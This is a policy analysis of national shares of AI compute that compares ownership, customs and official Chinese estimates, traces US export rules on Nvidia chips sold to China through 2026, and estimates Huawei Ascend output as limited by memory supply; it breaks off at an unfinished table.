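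Analysts' estimates imply, for example, that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. Meta had said it planned to buy 340,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips that year, the generation that includes the H100. That is 12.5% of the roughly 2.7 million Nvidia sold, which is reasonably close to the estimate. Epoch AI raised Meta's share to about 13% for 2025, because at a constant 11%, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's investment in a year when the company was spending heavily on AI.

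Export controls make Chinese purchases easier to identify. Nvidia designed the A800, H800 and H20 for the Chinese market, so its revenue from those chips gives a rough estimate of how many of them Chinese customers bought. Epoch AI adds earlier purchases of the A100 and AMD's chips for China. It assigns all of Huawei's Ascend chips to Chinese owners because it found no evidence of significant sales abroad.

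The five largest American owners (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) had 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Other American companies also own a good deal. The main American cloud providers have about 80%, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, a post that uses Epoch AI's data. China's share, just over 5%, has been falling and is smaller than that of any one of the top American companies.

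The ownership data probably understate what Chinese companies own:

- They leave out smuggled chips. Epoch AI's median estimate of smuggling through 2025 would add about three percentage points to China's share.
- The 5% covers only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips. Epoch AI has since begun to track Cambricon, a Chinese chip designer, but there are others.
- If the estimate of Chinese purchases is off by as much as the estimates for individual chips can be, the true share could be anywhere from about 3.5% to 8%, even before anyone adds the missing chips.

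Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* also assigns rented chips to the cloud company that rents them out, so chips that a Chinese developer rents from an American company count as American.

### The world stock at the end of 2025

Calculating national shares also requires a world total, and sales records are the best source for one. Epoch AI estimates that Google's 5 million H100e were roughly 25% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which implies a total of about 20 million. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* also puts the amount sold since 2022 at 20 million.

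The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* reported a lower total, more than 15 million, in January 2026. The two figures are compatible if the data for the lower one ended about three months before the data for the higher one, since a stock that grows 3.3-fold a year goes from 15 million to 20 million in that time.

The 20 million are chips that designers had delivered, and not all of them were running. Nvidia records a sale when it hands the hardware to its immediate customer, often a company that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach a data centre, where installation can take weeks or months. With a delay of two months, about 16 million H100e would have been running at the end of 2025. With a delay of three months, it would have been about 15 million. (The main American cloud providers also own about 16 million H100e, but that is a coincidence.)

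The delay affects national shares only if one country takes longer than another to install its chips. Epoch AI doesn't subtract retired chips, but this matters even less, because at recent growth rates chips sold before 2023 make up less than 3% of the total.

Dean predicted a stock of 18 million H100e for the end of 2025, so his world total was only about 10% too low. The stock has grown quickly since. Liang reports that the 60 or so large data centres have about 12 million H100e, or 27% of the world's installed compute. If those 12 million are all running, the world had about 44 million H100e in July 2026, already more than the 40 million Dean expected for the end of the year.

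### Customs records

The third method tracks chip shipments through customs records. As 何映辰 explains, companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so most of the world's supply leaves from one place and goes through customs. Epoch AI combines customs records from many countries with estimates of China's own production, which it bases on other sources because chips made in China may never cross a border.

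Raw trade statistics alone can't measure each country's share of AI compute. Customs authorities sort goods into broad product codes, and World Trade Atlas, a website that maps trade data, notes that the codes for processors and computers don't separate AI chips from ordinary chips and PCs. The records are also in money, so a rise in prices can look like a rise in quantity. To estimate compute from these records, a researcher has to pick out the AI hardware, convert its value into a number of chips, and convert that number into H100e.

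Re-exports are another difficulty. Suppose Taiwan sends $100 million of chips to Malaysia, where a factory builds them into servers and ships the servers to the United States for $130 million. Trade statistics would show $230 million of imports, although there is only one set of chips. Counting imports alone would credit Malaysia with over 40% of the chips, when it has none. Researchers therefore have to subtract each country's re-exports from its imports.

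The same problem distorts figures for chips in general. *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work* (2025), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, points out that United Nations data treat Hong Kong and mainland China as separate places, so a chip sent from one to the other counts as an export. The United States makes about 10% of the world's chips and reports only 3% of chip imports worldwide. Its production and reported imports together account for about half of the chips it uses. The rest presumably arrive inside finished products.

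Epoch AI's figures are for compute that "ended up" in each country, so they should exclude chips that only passed through, but it is less clear how many smuggled chips they include. The controls that smugglers break are American, so a smuggled server can still go through Chinese customs normally. Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. An estimate based on China's records would put those servers in China, while one based on Malaysia's would leave them in Malaysia. Neither would count servers that smugglers declared as something else. The customs figure of about 10% therefore probably includes some smuggled chips, but not all of them.

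Customs records are also more up to date than the other two sources. They cover the first half of 2026, when the American share of new compute was 78%. Nearly half of all the compute added since 2022 was added in those six months, so an overall American share of 72% implies a share of about two thirds up to the end of 2025.

By ownership, the American share at that date was at least 80%. The gap of about 14 points would represent nearly 3 million H100e that American companies own in other countries. Some of the gap may be error, since the two methods have little in common, but American cloud companies do often build data centres abroad, and some Chinese developers rent compute there.

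### China's official figures

Official Chinese publications often give China a much larger share of the world's "computing power" than any of these methods do, mainly because they count more kinds of hardware. A national total can include ordinary servers and scientific supercomputers as well as AI chips, and China has a larger share of the world's ordinary servers than of its AI chips.

For example, suppose the world has 100 units of AI compute and 50 units of ordinary computing power. A country with 8 units of AI compute and 15 units of ordinary computing power has 8% of the AI compute but over 15% of all computing power. Both percentages are accurate, but only the 8% is relevant to a race to build AGI.

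Figures from China's industry ministry for "intelligent computing", the official term for AI compute, are closer to the measure needed for a scenario. Hart (2026) reports in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030* that the ministry wants 9,800 exaFLOPS by 2030, with $532 billion of planned investment over five years. One exaFLOPS is a billion billion operations per second, which at 16-bit precision is the rated speed of 1,000 H100s. The target would therefore be 9.8 million H100e.

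An official total in exaFLOPS is hard to use without knowing the precision of the operations it counts. An H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so if the ministry counts 8-bit operations, its target is only 4.9 million H100e. If it counts 32-bit operations, which an H100 runs at most half as fast as 16-bit ones, the target is about 20 million or more.

If the ministry's target is read as 16-bit computing power, it is surprisingly modest, at 9.8 million H100e in 2030. In *AI 2027*, Chinese developers already use 13 million H100e at the end of 2027, although that figure includes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The target is also less than 10% of the world stock that Dean projects for 2027, and the world will presumably have much more by 2030. The large official shares come from the wide definition of computing power, and the ministry's plans for AI chips are not evidence that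 China has far more of them than outside researchers think.

### Gigawatts and H100-equivalents

A share measured in gigawatts overstates the computing capacity of a country with inefficient chips, as with China in *Europe 2031*. Take two countries, one of which has chips that need 2.5 times as much power for the same rated speed, the ratio that forecast's figures for China imply:

| | Compute | Power per H100e | Total power | Share of compute | Share of power |
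| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Country A | 9M H100e | 0.7 kW | 6.3 GW | 90% | 78% |
| Country B | 1M H100e | 1.75 kW | 1.75 GW | 10% | 22% |

Country B's share of power is more than twice its share of compute. If it replaced its chips with enough of Country A's to keep the same computing speed, its electricity use would fall by 60%.

A ratio of 2.5 is about what one would expect for China. Pilz and colleagues found that the energy efficiency of leading AI supercomputers improved 1.34-fold a year. Dean thinks Chinese chips are about three years behind Nvidia's, and three years at that rate comes to 1.34³, or about 2.4. China also has many Nvidia chips, but some of those are inefficient by this measure too, because Nvidia slowed them to comply with the export rules.

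Forecasts in gigawatts can also differ by a factor of two depending on what they include. Epoch AI counts only the power used by the chips, but a whole data centre needs roughly twice as much because servers, networks and cooling also use electricity. The Decoder gives just over 10 GW for the 15 million H100e in Epoch AI's January edition. At the same rate, the 20 million H100e at the end of 2025 would need about 13 GW for the chips alone and 27 GW for whole data centres.

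The second number is close to the 30 GW that *Europe 2031* gives for the start of 2026. That figure is about twice what Dean expected, even though he was nearly right about the number of H100e. The two forecasts probably differ less in the number of chips than in the electricity counted for each chip.

### Which measure fits which claim

The right measure depends on what the scenario says will happen:

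| Claim in the scenario | Where to start | What to adjust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One country's AI research is faster | Ownership, in H100e | Add smuggled chips and compute rented abroad |
| One government cuts off or seizes the other's compute | Location, from customs records | Separate out foreign-owned chips |
| One country can do a larger training run | Surveys of the largest sites | Leave out planned sites, and compare single sites instead of national totals |
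| New export rules change the balance | Shares of new compute | Work out how quickly the stock would follow |
| AI runs short of electricity | Gigawatts for whole data centres | Convert to H100e before comparing countries |

Cluster surveys, sales records and customs data don't directly measure how much compute is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) presents estimates of how much compute five of the leading AI developers use for research, training and running their models. These estimates help with questions about single companies, but they can't be added up to get a national share because they cover only five developers.

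H100e can also be the wrong unit if a scenario depends on how many AI agents each country can run at once. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that this capacity has grown faster than rated compute. So a country that buys the newest chips may be further ahead in running agents than its share of H100e suggests.

In *AI 2027*, Chinese developers use 13% of world AI compute. The ownership estimate of just over 5% is the better starting point for testing that figure, although the customs estimate of about 10% is closer to it. The ownership estimate leaves out smuggled chips and rented foreign compute, so a researcher can estimate each separately and add it. The customs estimate probably includes some smuggled servers, so adding a separate smuggling estimate would count them twice.

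## Counting legal sales through the changes in US and Chinese rules

Epoch AI's ownership estimate already includes the AI chips that Nvidia and AMD sold legally to Chinese customers up to the end of 2025, so the main task is to add later sales. Adding up announcements isn't enough, because orders, permitted sales and deliveries differ widely. Chinese companies had ordered more than two million Nvidia H200s by January 2026, and US rules would have allowed perhaps one million, but only 30,000 to 90,000 seem to have reached buyers by November.

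Permissions, orders, shipments and installations are separate events, and most overestimates of legal sales come from counting permissions or orders as deliveries. Chips provide compute only once they are installed, but installations leave few public records, so deliveries are usually the best available figure.

### The first two rules and the chips Nvidia designed around them

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department barred exports to China of AI chips at least as capable as Nvidia's A100. The rule applied only to chips that exceeded limits on both arithmetic speed and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia kept the arithmetic speed the same and slowed the connections to make the A800 and H800, versions of the A100 and H100 that it could still sell in China. An A800 counts as 0.31 H100e and an H800 as 1, so for a year the rule hardly reduced the compute in each chip. Slower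 connections make large training runs harder, but H100e doesn't measure that.

There is no good public count of A800 and H800 deliveries, but ownership data give a ceiling. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's 20 million H100e at the end of 2025, or about a million. Subtracting the H20s, which came after the A800 and H800, leaves about 800,000. That remainder also includes Huawei's chips, older A100s and AMD's chips, so the A800s and H800s must total well under 800,000 H100e.

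In October 2023 the department dropped the limit on connections and set a stricter limit on arithmetic speed, which ruled out both chips. Nvidia then released the H20, which has about 15% of an H100's arithmetic speed and is just under the new limit. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese buyers bought about $18 billion of H20s, or 220,000 H100e, before the ban of April 2025. At 0.15 H100e each, that is about 1.5 million chips at roughly $12,000 apiece.

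The 220,000 H100e are about 2.5% of Dean's estimate of the world stock at the end of 2024. Chinese buyers paid about $82,000 for each H100e, while Microsoft, by Dean's figures, paid about $39,000 in 2024. Until April 2025, the controls worked more by raising the price of computing power for Chinese buyers than by stopping purchases.

### Why the H20 is worth more for running models

Chinese companies had a reason to pay that price. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic but gave it faster memory than the H100 has:

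| | H20 | H200 | B300 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation | Hopper | Hopper | Blackwell |
| 16-bit operations per second | 148 trillion | 989 trillion | about 2,500 trillion |
| H100e | 0.15 | 1.0 | about 2.5 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB per second) | 4.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Bandwidth relative to an H100 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The H200 is an H100 with better memory, so it counts as one H100e. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, likewise gives the H200 over six times the H20's processing power. The H200's memory bandwidth is only 20% higher than the H20's.

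Memory speed matters because a model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory. An H20 reads a 70-gigabyte model in about 17 milliseconds, so it can generate at most 57 tokens a second for one user. The limit for an H200 is 69, so the two chips are nearly equal when serving a single user.

A chip can also serve many users with one reading of the model, and here the H20's weak arithmetic tells. At 16-bit precision each number takes two bytes and needs two operations per user, a multiplication and an addition, which comes to one operation per byte per user:

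- H20: 148 trillion operations ÷ 4.0 trillion bytes = 37 users
- H200: 989 trillion operations ÷ 4.8 trillion bytes = about 206 users

Beyond those numbers, the chip slows down for every user. This calculation leaves out the record of each user's conversation, which the chip must also store and reread. With long conversations, memory stays the bottleneck for longer, and the H20 does better than the calculation suggests.

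An H20 can therefore do the work of 0.15 to 1.2 H100s, depending on the job. The 1.5 million H20s count as 220,000 H100s for training, but could count as up to 1.8 million for work limited entirely by memory. A scenario about training bigger models should use the 220,000 figure. That figure is probably much too low for a scenario about running AI agents, though 1.8 million is too high for any realistic mix of work.

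### The H20 ban and a reversal that led to few sales

In April 2025, the month *AI 2027* came out, the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell H20s to China. Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of them in the quarter to 27 April. It said that it could not ship another $2.5 billion that quarter and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the next. At $12,000 a chip, those lost sales come to nearly 900,000 H20s, or about 130,000 H100e. (Chinese buyers could still turn to smugglers, a separate channel.)

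Nvidia said in July that the US government had promised to grant the licences after all. In August, Nvidia agreed to give the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. The legal basis was doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, has since said that Nvidia's general counsel thought the arrangement illegal, according to EconoTimes' *Meeks Says Nvidia Counsel Considered U.S. Government's H20 Sales Share Illegal* (2026).

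Very few H20s reached China after the July announcement, this time because Beijing objected. At the end of July, the Chinese internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security holes in the H20. Nvidia denied they existed, but officials then pressed companies to avoid the chip. Nvidia's accounts for the quarter to October 2025 show about $50 million of H20 sales, which would be around 4,000 chips, or 600 H100e. An estimate that assumed sales had returned to normal after the announcement would have added several hundred thousand H20s a quarter to China's total.

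Chinese buyers also showed little interest in the RTX 6000D, another chip that Nvidia had slowed to meet the rules. They thought it was too expensive for its performance, according to the Korean news story *中 빅테크 "46조원어치 칩 달라"…주문 폭주에 엔비디아도 난감* (Kwon, 2026).

### The H200 decision and the January rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell H200s to approved customers in China. He had declined to allow the B30A, a reduced Blackwell chip for the Chinese market. McGuire points out that the H200 has 20% more memory bandwidth than the B30A.

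The Commerce Department put the decision into effect in January 2026 with a rule that lets it review licence applications case by case for chips up to the level of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026), a study from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, describes two conditions that affect how many chips can be exported. Exports of a chip to China can't exceed half the volume shipped for use in the United States, a limit that works out at between 787,000 and one million chips for the H200. The applicant must also certify that the exports won't leave American customers with fewer chips or longer waits.

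The US government's share rose to 25%, this time as a tariff. Nvidia's chips come from Taiwan, so under the arrangement they went through the United States first, where the government could tax them as imports, presumably to get around the ban on export taxes.

IFP reports that Chinese companies had ordered more than two million H200s by January, when Nvidia had about 700,000 in stock. Nvidia restarted production and made another 250,000 by early March, then stopped because Beijing had not approved the imports. In mid-March Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that China had given its approval and production would restart.

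After that, American licences don't seem to have held up deliveries. By May the Commerce Department had approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, had pressed his staff to go faster. Yet AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) reports that on 14 July Kessler told Congress exports so far had been "minimal". He was counting Hong Kong as well as the mainland, according to Quaggin (2026), in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*.

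The first significant deliveries, to ByteDance and Tencent, came in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's US allowance at up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland. If all ten approved companies had the same allowance, the total would be one million chips, the top of IFP's range for the cap.

### From two million orders to tens of thousands of chips

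By November, the published figures for the H200 differed by a factor of more than 20:

| What the figure describes | H200s (equal to H100e) | Date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chinese orders | more than 2 million | January 2026 |
| Most that the American cap would allow | 787,000 to 1 million | IFP's estimate, March 2026 |
| Chips waiting in Hong Kong | about 600,000 | November 2026 |
| Imports Beijing might approve in total | fewer than 200,000 | July 2026 |
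| Sales in Nvidia's accounts | about 89,000 | Quarter to 25 October 2026 |
| Chips that large internet companies had obtained | about 10,000 each for several companies | November 2026 |
| Chips installed and running | no public figure | |

The Hong Kong figure comes from two unnamed people quoted in a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The story also reports that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 H200s, for training only, and wanted companies to run their finished models on Chinese processors.

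The sales figure is firmer. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on an earnings call that the company sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter to 25 October (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). That is about 89,000 H200s at the $27,000 per chip that IFP reports for Chinese orders. The true number would be somewhat lower if the $2.4 billion includes other equipment, and higher if large buyers got a discount.

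These two figures are hard to reconcile. At the same price, 600,000 H200s would be worth about $16 billion, nearly seven times what Nvidia reported, and Kessler's testimony rules out large shipments before mid-July. Nvidia may still own most of the chips in Hong Kong, in which case it wouldn't yet have recorded a sale. The anonymous estimate could also be too high. In either case, Chinese companies would have fewer than 600,000 working H200s.

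They would struggle to use 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong anyway, because it can't supply the power, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. That many chips would need about 800 megawatts, based on the roughly 1.35 kW per H100e for a whole data centre implied by Epoch AI's totals for the end of 2025.

A reasonable estimate of legal H200 deliveries is therefore 30,000 to 90,000 H100e. The low end assumes that three companies received 10,000 each, and the high end counts everything in Nvidia's accounts. Even 90,000 is about 0.2% of the 44 million H100e the world had in July 2026.

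### The position in December 2026

On the same earnings call, on 17 November, Kress said that Nvidia had stopped shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had none in its sales forecast. She gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent.

House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus for limits on chip exports, and lawmakers were pressing for at least four bills, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced chips, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track them. On 16 November the Commerce Department extended its licence requirements to advanced chips bound for Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and to data centres offering large amounts of compute to Chinese customers, according to Ganglani's *What's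 at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (2026). Those changes mainly affect chip smuggling and compute rental.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November but did not resolve their disagreements over AI chips and export controls, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). The US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, so the rules could soon change again in either direction.

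At the start of December, Nvidia had US approval to sell H200s to China but was no longer selling them there, and Beijing had not approved large imports.

| Period | Main Nvidia chip open to China | H100e per chip | Chips delivered | Total H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2022 to October 2023 | A800 and H800 | 0.31 and 1.0 | No good count | Well under 800,000 |
| Early 2024 to April 2025 | H20 | 0.15 | About 1.5 million | 220,000 |
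| April to July 2025 | None of these without a licence | – | Almost none | Almost none |
| July to October 2025 | H20, under licence | 0.15 | About 4,000 | About 600 |
| January to mid-July 2026 | H200, under licence | 1.0 | "Minimal" | Very few |
| Mid-July to October 2026 | H200, under licence | 1.0 | 30,000 to 90,000 | 30,000 to 90,000 |
| Since mid-November 2026 | None of these | – | None | None |

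Including the H20s that Nvidia sold in early 2025, about 57,000 H100e, these sales have given China at most about 150,000 H100e since the start of that year. That is little more than 1% of the almost 12 million that Chinese developers would have to add by the end of 2027 to match *AI 2027*, and nearly two thirds of that period has passed. Dean expected China's big companies to have only slightly more trouble buying chips than before, which has been wrong so far.

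In 2027, people will probably be tempted to use another large figure, the number of Nvidia RTX PRO 5500 cards ordered by Chinese buyers. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million, and orders from all of China exceed six million, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Nvidia can sell these professional workstation cards without a licence. Kwon reports that commercial shipments should begin in early 2027 and that buyers mainly want the cards for running models.

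American rules limit a workstation card to about 0.3 H100e, so six million would be at most 1.8 million H100e. But Nvidia has said it can make no more than three million worldwide in 2027, and one of BNN Bloomberg's sources expected it to fill 5% to 10% of the orders. A later report, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order*, lowers that to 1%:

| Share of six million orders filled | Cards | H100e at most |
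| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 6 million | 1.8 million |
| 10% | 600,000 | 180,000 |
| 5% | 300,000 | 90,000 |
| 1% | 60,000 | 18,000 |

One buyer, Shenzhen-listed Tansun Technology, disclosed an order for 20,000 cards and warned its shareholders that the delivery might be late or smaller than planned.

### Would selling more slow Huawei down?

The people who argue over these sales mostly agree that China is short of chips, but they disagree about how the sales affect Huawei. Huang, who had an obvious interest as head of Nvidia, said in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The argument for selling is that Chinese developers who build on Nvidia's chips keep relying on its software, while Huawei loses customers and the revenue it would spend on better chips.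 On this view, ending US sales would give Huawei a protected home market.

The Chinese government seems to think Nvidia's sales hurt domestic chipmakers, because it has held back H200s that Chinese companies want and told those companies to run models on Chinese processors. Its behavior is the best evidence that the sales do hurt them.

McGuire replies that Huawei can't make enough of its Ascend 910C chips to meet domestic demand, because controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit its output. If Huawei sells everything it makes either way, an imported H200 adds to China's compute without taking a sale from Huawei. This seems right for the next couple of years but is less convincing over a decade, because the number of developers who learn to use Huawei's software today affects how useful its chips will be once it can make more of them.

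Beijing's quotas also weaken the case for selling. Beijing can admit enough foreign chips for the training jobs that Huawei's chips do badly and keep the rest of the market for Huawei, which gives China the compute without much dependence on foreign suppliers. Selling could still slow Huawei if Chinese companies could buy as many H200s as they liked, but Washington has not had that option.

The case against selling chips to China starts from its shortage of computing power. McGuire thinks computing power is the one American advantage, because China equals or beats the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. He notes that DeepSeek has repeatedly called access to compute its biggest constraint. High prices also suggest that Chinese buyers can't easily do without the chips. AsiaOne reports that sellers on the mainland were asking more than 6 million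 yuan for a server with eight H200s by the end of October, about three times the price a year earlier. That is roughly $110,000 per chip, including its share of the server, while Nvidia reportedly charged $27,000 for the chip alone.

One objection is that Beijing turned the chips away. Soon after the H200 decision, McGuire wrote that the refusal of H20s was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to get better chips. That was plausible at the time, but Washington then offered a chip with over six times the H20's arithmetic throughput, and Beijing held most of those back too. It may have been holding out for Blackwell chips, but almost a year of delay is hard to explain as purely a bargaining tactic. It seems more likely that Beijing will accept a few years of scarcity to build up its own industry, which a forecast based only on the American rules would miss.

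The effect also depends on how many chips are sold. McGuire assumed that Nvidia would export three million H200s to China in 2026, which would have given the country more compute in one year than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. Three million is at least three times what the January rule allowed and more than 30 times the sales in Nvidia's accounts. Sales on that scale have not happened, though his argument about what they would do may well be correct.

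### Do exports take chips from American buyers?

The January rule requires applicants to certify that their exports won't reduce supply for American customers, but it includes no method for checking this. IFP proposes a two-part test because chips for China can come from existing inventory or new production.

Chips already in stock fail the test if any American customer would have bought them at the price offered to China. IFP finds only weak evidence that one would have. Recorded sales of H100s and H200s fell from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025, as buyers moved on to Blackwell chips. But the median price of renting an H200 rose from about $3.20 an hour to $4.00 during 2025, so the work that H200s do was still in demand. Chinese buyers were also paying $27,000 a chip when online prices in the United States were $30,000 to $34,000. Only Nvidia and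 its customers know whether any American buyer would have paid $27,000.

For new chips, IFP finds strong evidence that Chinese and American orders need the same inputs, that at least one of those inputs is scarce, and that it would otherwise have gone into chips for American customers. Nvidia's H200s and newer chips use the same kinds of factory capacity for processors, memory and packaging. The three big makers of high-bandwidth memory had sold out for 2026, and demand for TSMC's most advanced production lines was about three times their capacity. When Nvidia stopped making H200s in March, it reportedly moved the capacity to its next generation, Vera Rubin, to meet American demand.

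IFP also estimates the cost. An H200 uses six stacks of memory and a B200 uses eight of the same type, so the memory in 100,000 H200s would be enough for 75,000 B200s. IFP's figures put a B200 at about 2.3 times the speed of an H200:

0.75 × 2.3 ≈ 1.7

Each new H200 made for China would therefore leave American buyers with about 1.7 H100e less compute. This assumes that memory makers can't increase their output, which is roughly true for a year or so. Over time, extra orders from China would help pay for new factories, and the loss would shrink.

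Sales from old stock and sales of newly made chips affect national shares differently. An H200 from old stock that no American buyer wanted adds one H100e to China's total and takes nothing from the United States. A newly made H200 also adds one H100e to China's total, but it reduces the US total by up to 1.7 and so lowers the world total by up to 0.7. By IFP's figures, the 250,000 H200s that Nvidia made for China by early March deprived American buyers of up to 425,000 H100e, several times more than Chinese companies have received from all H200 sales so far.

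## Counting Huawei's output and what it is worth

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter as many as Nvidia, but that together they will have less than 4% of the computing power of Nvidia's. These comparisons matter more now that Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, because most of the AI chips Chinese companies can still buy openly are Huawei's Ascends. Huawei announces its chips' speeds and launch dates but not how many it makes, so outsiders have to estimate production from the parts that go into them. Epoch AI's September 2026 report has the most detailed public estimate.

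### The scarcest part sets the total

An AI chip is a package that holds one or more processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic) and, usually, several stacks of high-bandwidth memory. After cutting the dies from a wafer, a factory throws away the defective ones, and a packaging company joins the good ones to the memory. A package can't work with a part missing, so the scarcest part sets the total:

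chips = packaging yield × the smaller of (working dies ÷ dies per chip) and (memory stacks ÷ stacks per chip)

The Ascend 910C, Huawei's main chip in 2025, needs two dies and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Suppose Huawei has 3 million working dies and 2 million stacks, and 80% of the chips it packages work. It has enough dies for 1.5 million chips but enough memory to package only 250,000, of which 200,000 work. Another million dies wouldn't increase that number, because memory is the limit.

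In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, would produce about 2 million memory stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). The firm thought Huawei could make more than 5 million if memory were unlimited.

### Why dies are less scarce than memory

Export controls limit both parts. SMIC, Huawei's main chipmaker, lacks the most advanced lithography machines, so it has to print each fine layer in several passes on older ones. This slows production and causes more defects.

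Larger dies are more likely to contain a defect, and a single defect can ruin a die. In an example from Epoch AI, 70% of phone chips measuring 137 mm² work. At the same defect rate, about 18% of the 910C's 665 mm² dies would work, and about 35% of the 400 mm² dies in its successor, the Ascend 950. More of the smaller dies also fit on a wafer, roughly 140 instead of 80. A wafer would therefore yield about 50 working dies for the 950 and 14 for the 910C, which is probably why Huawei made the new dies smaller.

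At 50 working dies per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month would be enough for 6 million Ascend 950s a year:

20,000 × 50 ÷ 2 × 12 = 6 million

Patel and colleagues estimate that SMIC will have capacity for 60,000 advanced-chip wafers a month in 2026, and they call this estimate conservative. Even if SMIC's yields were several times worse than in this example, Huawei would probably still run out of memory before it ran out of chips from SMIC.

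McGuire is more doubtful about SMIC. He points out that the 950 has a lower rated speed than the 910C, which is odd for a new generation, and suggests that SMIC may be struggling to make high-performing chips in volume. That fits the yield example, since SMIC could be bad at making large dies and still make enough small ones.

Memory is harder to replace. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron dominate the market for advanced HBM, which is made of stacked dies with thousands of connections running through them. CXMT planned to start producing HBM3E, the type used in Nvidia's H200, before the end of 2026. In October, only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with about 70% at SK Hynix (Popa, 2026, *CXMT to start AI memory production*). China's memory industry is trying to expand despite restrictions on importing critical equipment (Hess, 2026, *CXMT to start HBM3E production despite low yields amid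 tight domestic market*).

The Chinese government seems to see HBM as the bottleneck too. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks in 2025 it asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but didn't ask for lithography machines or more access to TSMC.

The prices of two Huawei chips show the memory shortage. The Ascend 950PR and 950DT have the same processor dies, but the 950DT has faster memory. Reuters' *Exclusive-China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026) gives a price of just over 80,000 yuan for a 950PR card and more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000) for a 950DT. Most of the difference presumably comes from the cost of the memory and the premium buyers will pay for it.

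### The foreign parts behind production to 2025

Until 2025, Huawei mostly avoided both limits by using foreign parts. It got more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC through a proxy company. A 910B takes one die and a 910C takes two, so that was enough to make 800,000 of the 910B and 1.05 million of the 910C.

The memory came mainly from Samsung, and most of it was legal when it shipped. The United States announced its HBM controls on 2 December 2024 and gave companies until the end of the month to comply. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent 7 million stacks to China that month. Chinese companies accumulated 13 million stacks in all, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

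SemiAnalysis estimates that Huawei used these parts to ship 507,000 Ascends in 2024 and 805,000 in 2025. SMIC also made dies in 2025, but Huawei didn't have enough memory for all of them.

Epoch AI used the same stockpile to estimate how much memory Huawei had left for 2026:

| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Stacks that Chinese companies stockpiled | 13 million |
| Huawei's share, assumed to be 80% | 10.4 million |
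| Stacks used for 300,000 910Bs and 610,000 910Cs, including packaging losses | 7.6 million |
| Stacks left at the start of 2026 | 2.8 million |
| 910Cs from those stacks, at eight each and an 80% packaging yield | 280,000 |

Because Huawei used smuggled memory in 2025, it had enough of the stockpile left for another 150,000 chips, which brings the total to 430,000. This total depends heavily on the assumption that Huawei received 80% of the stockpile. If it received only 70%, it would have had 1.5 million stacks left, and the 280,000 chips counted before adding the effect of smuggled memory would fall to 150,000.

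### Where the 1.5 million chips come from

Epoch AI estimated the memory available from each source in 2026 and assigned it to the chip that could use it. The H100e figures below are based on each chip's rated speed, which is 0.51 H100e for either version of the 950 and 0.76 for the 910C.

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips | H100e |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
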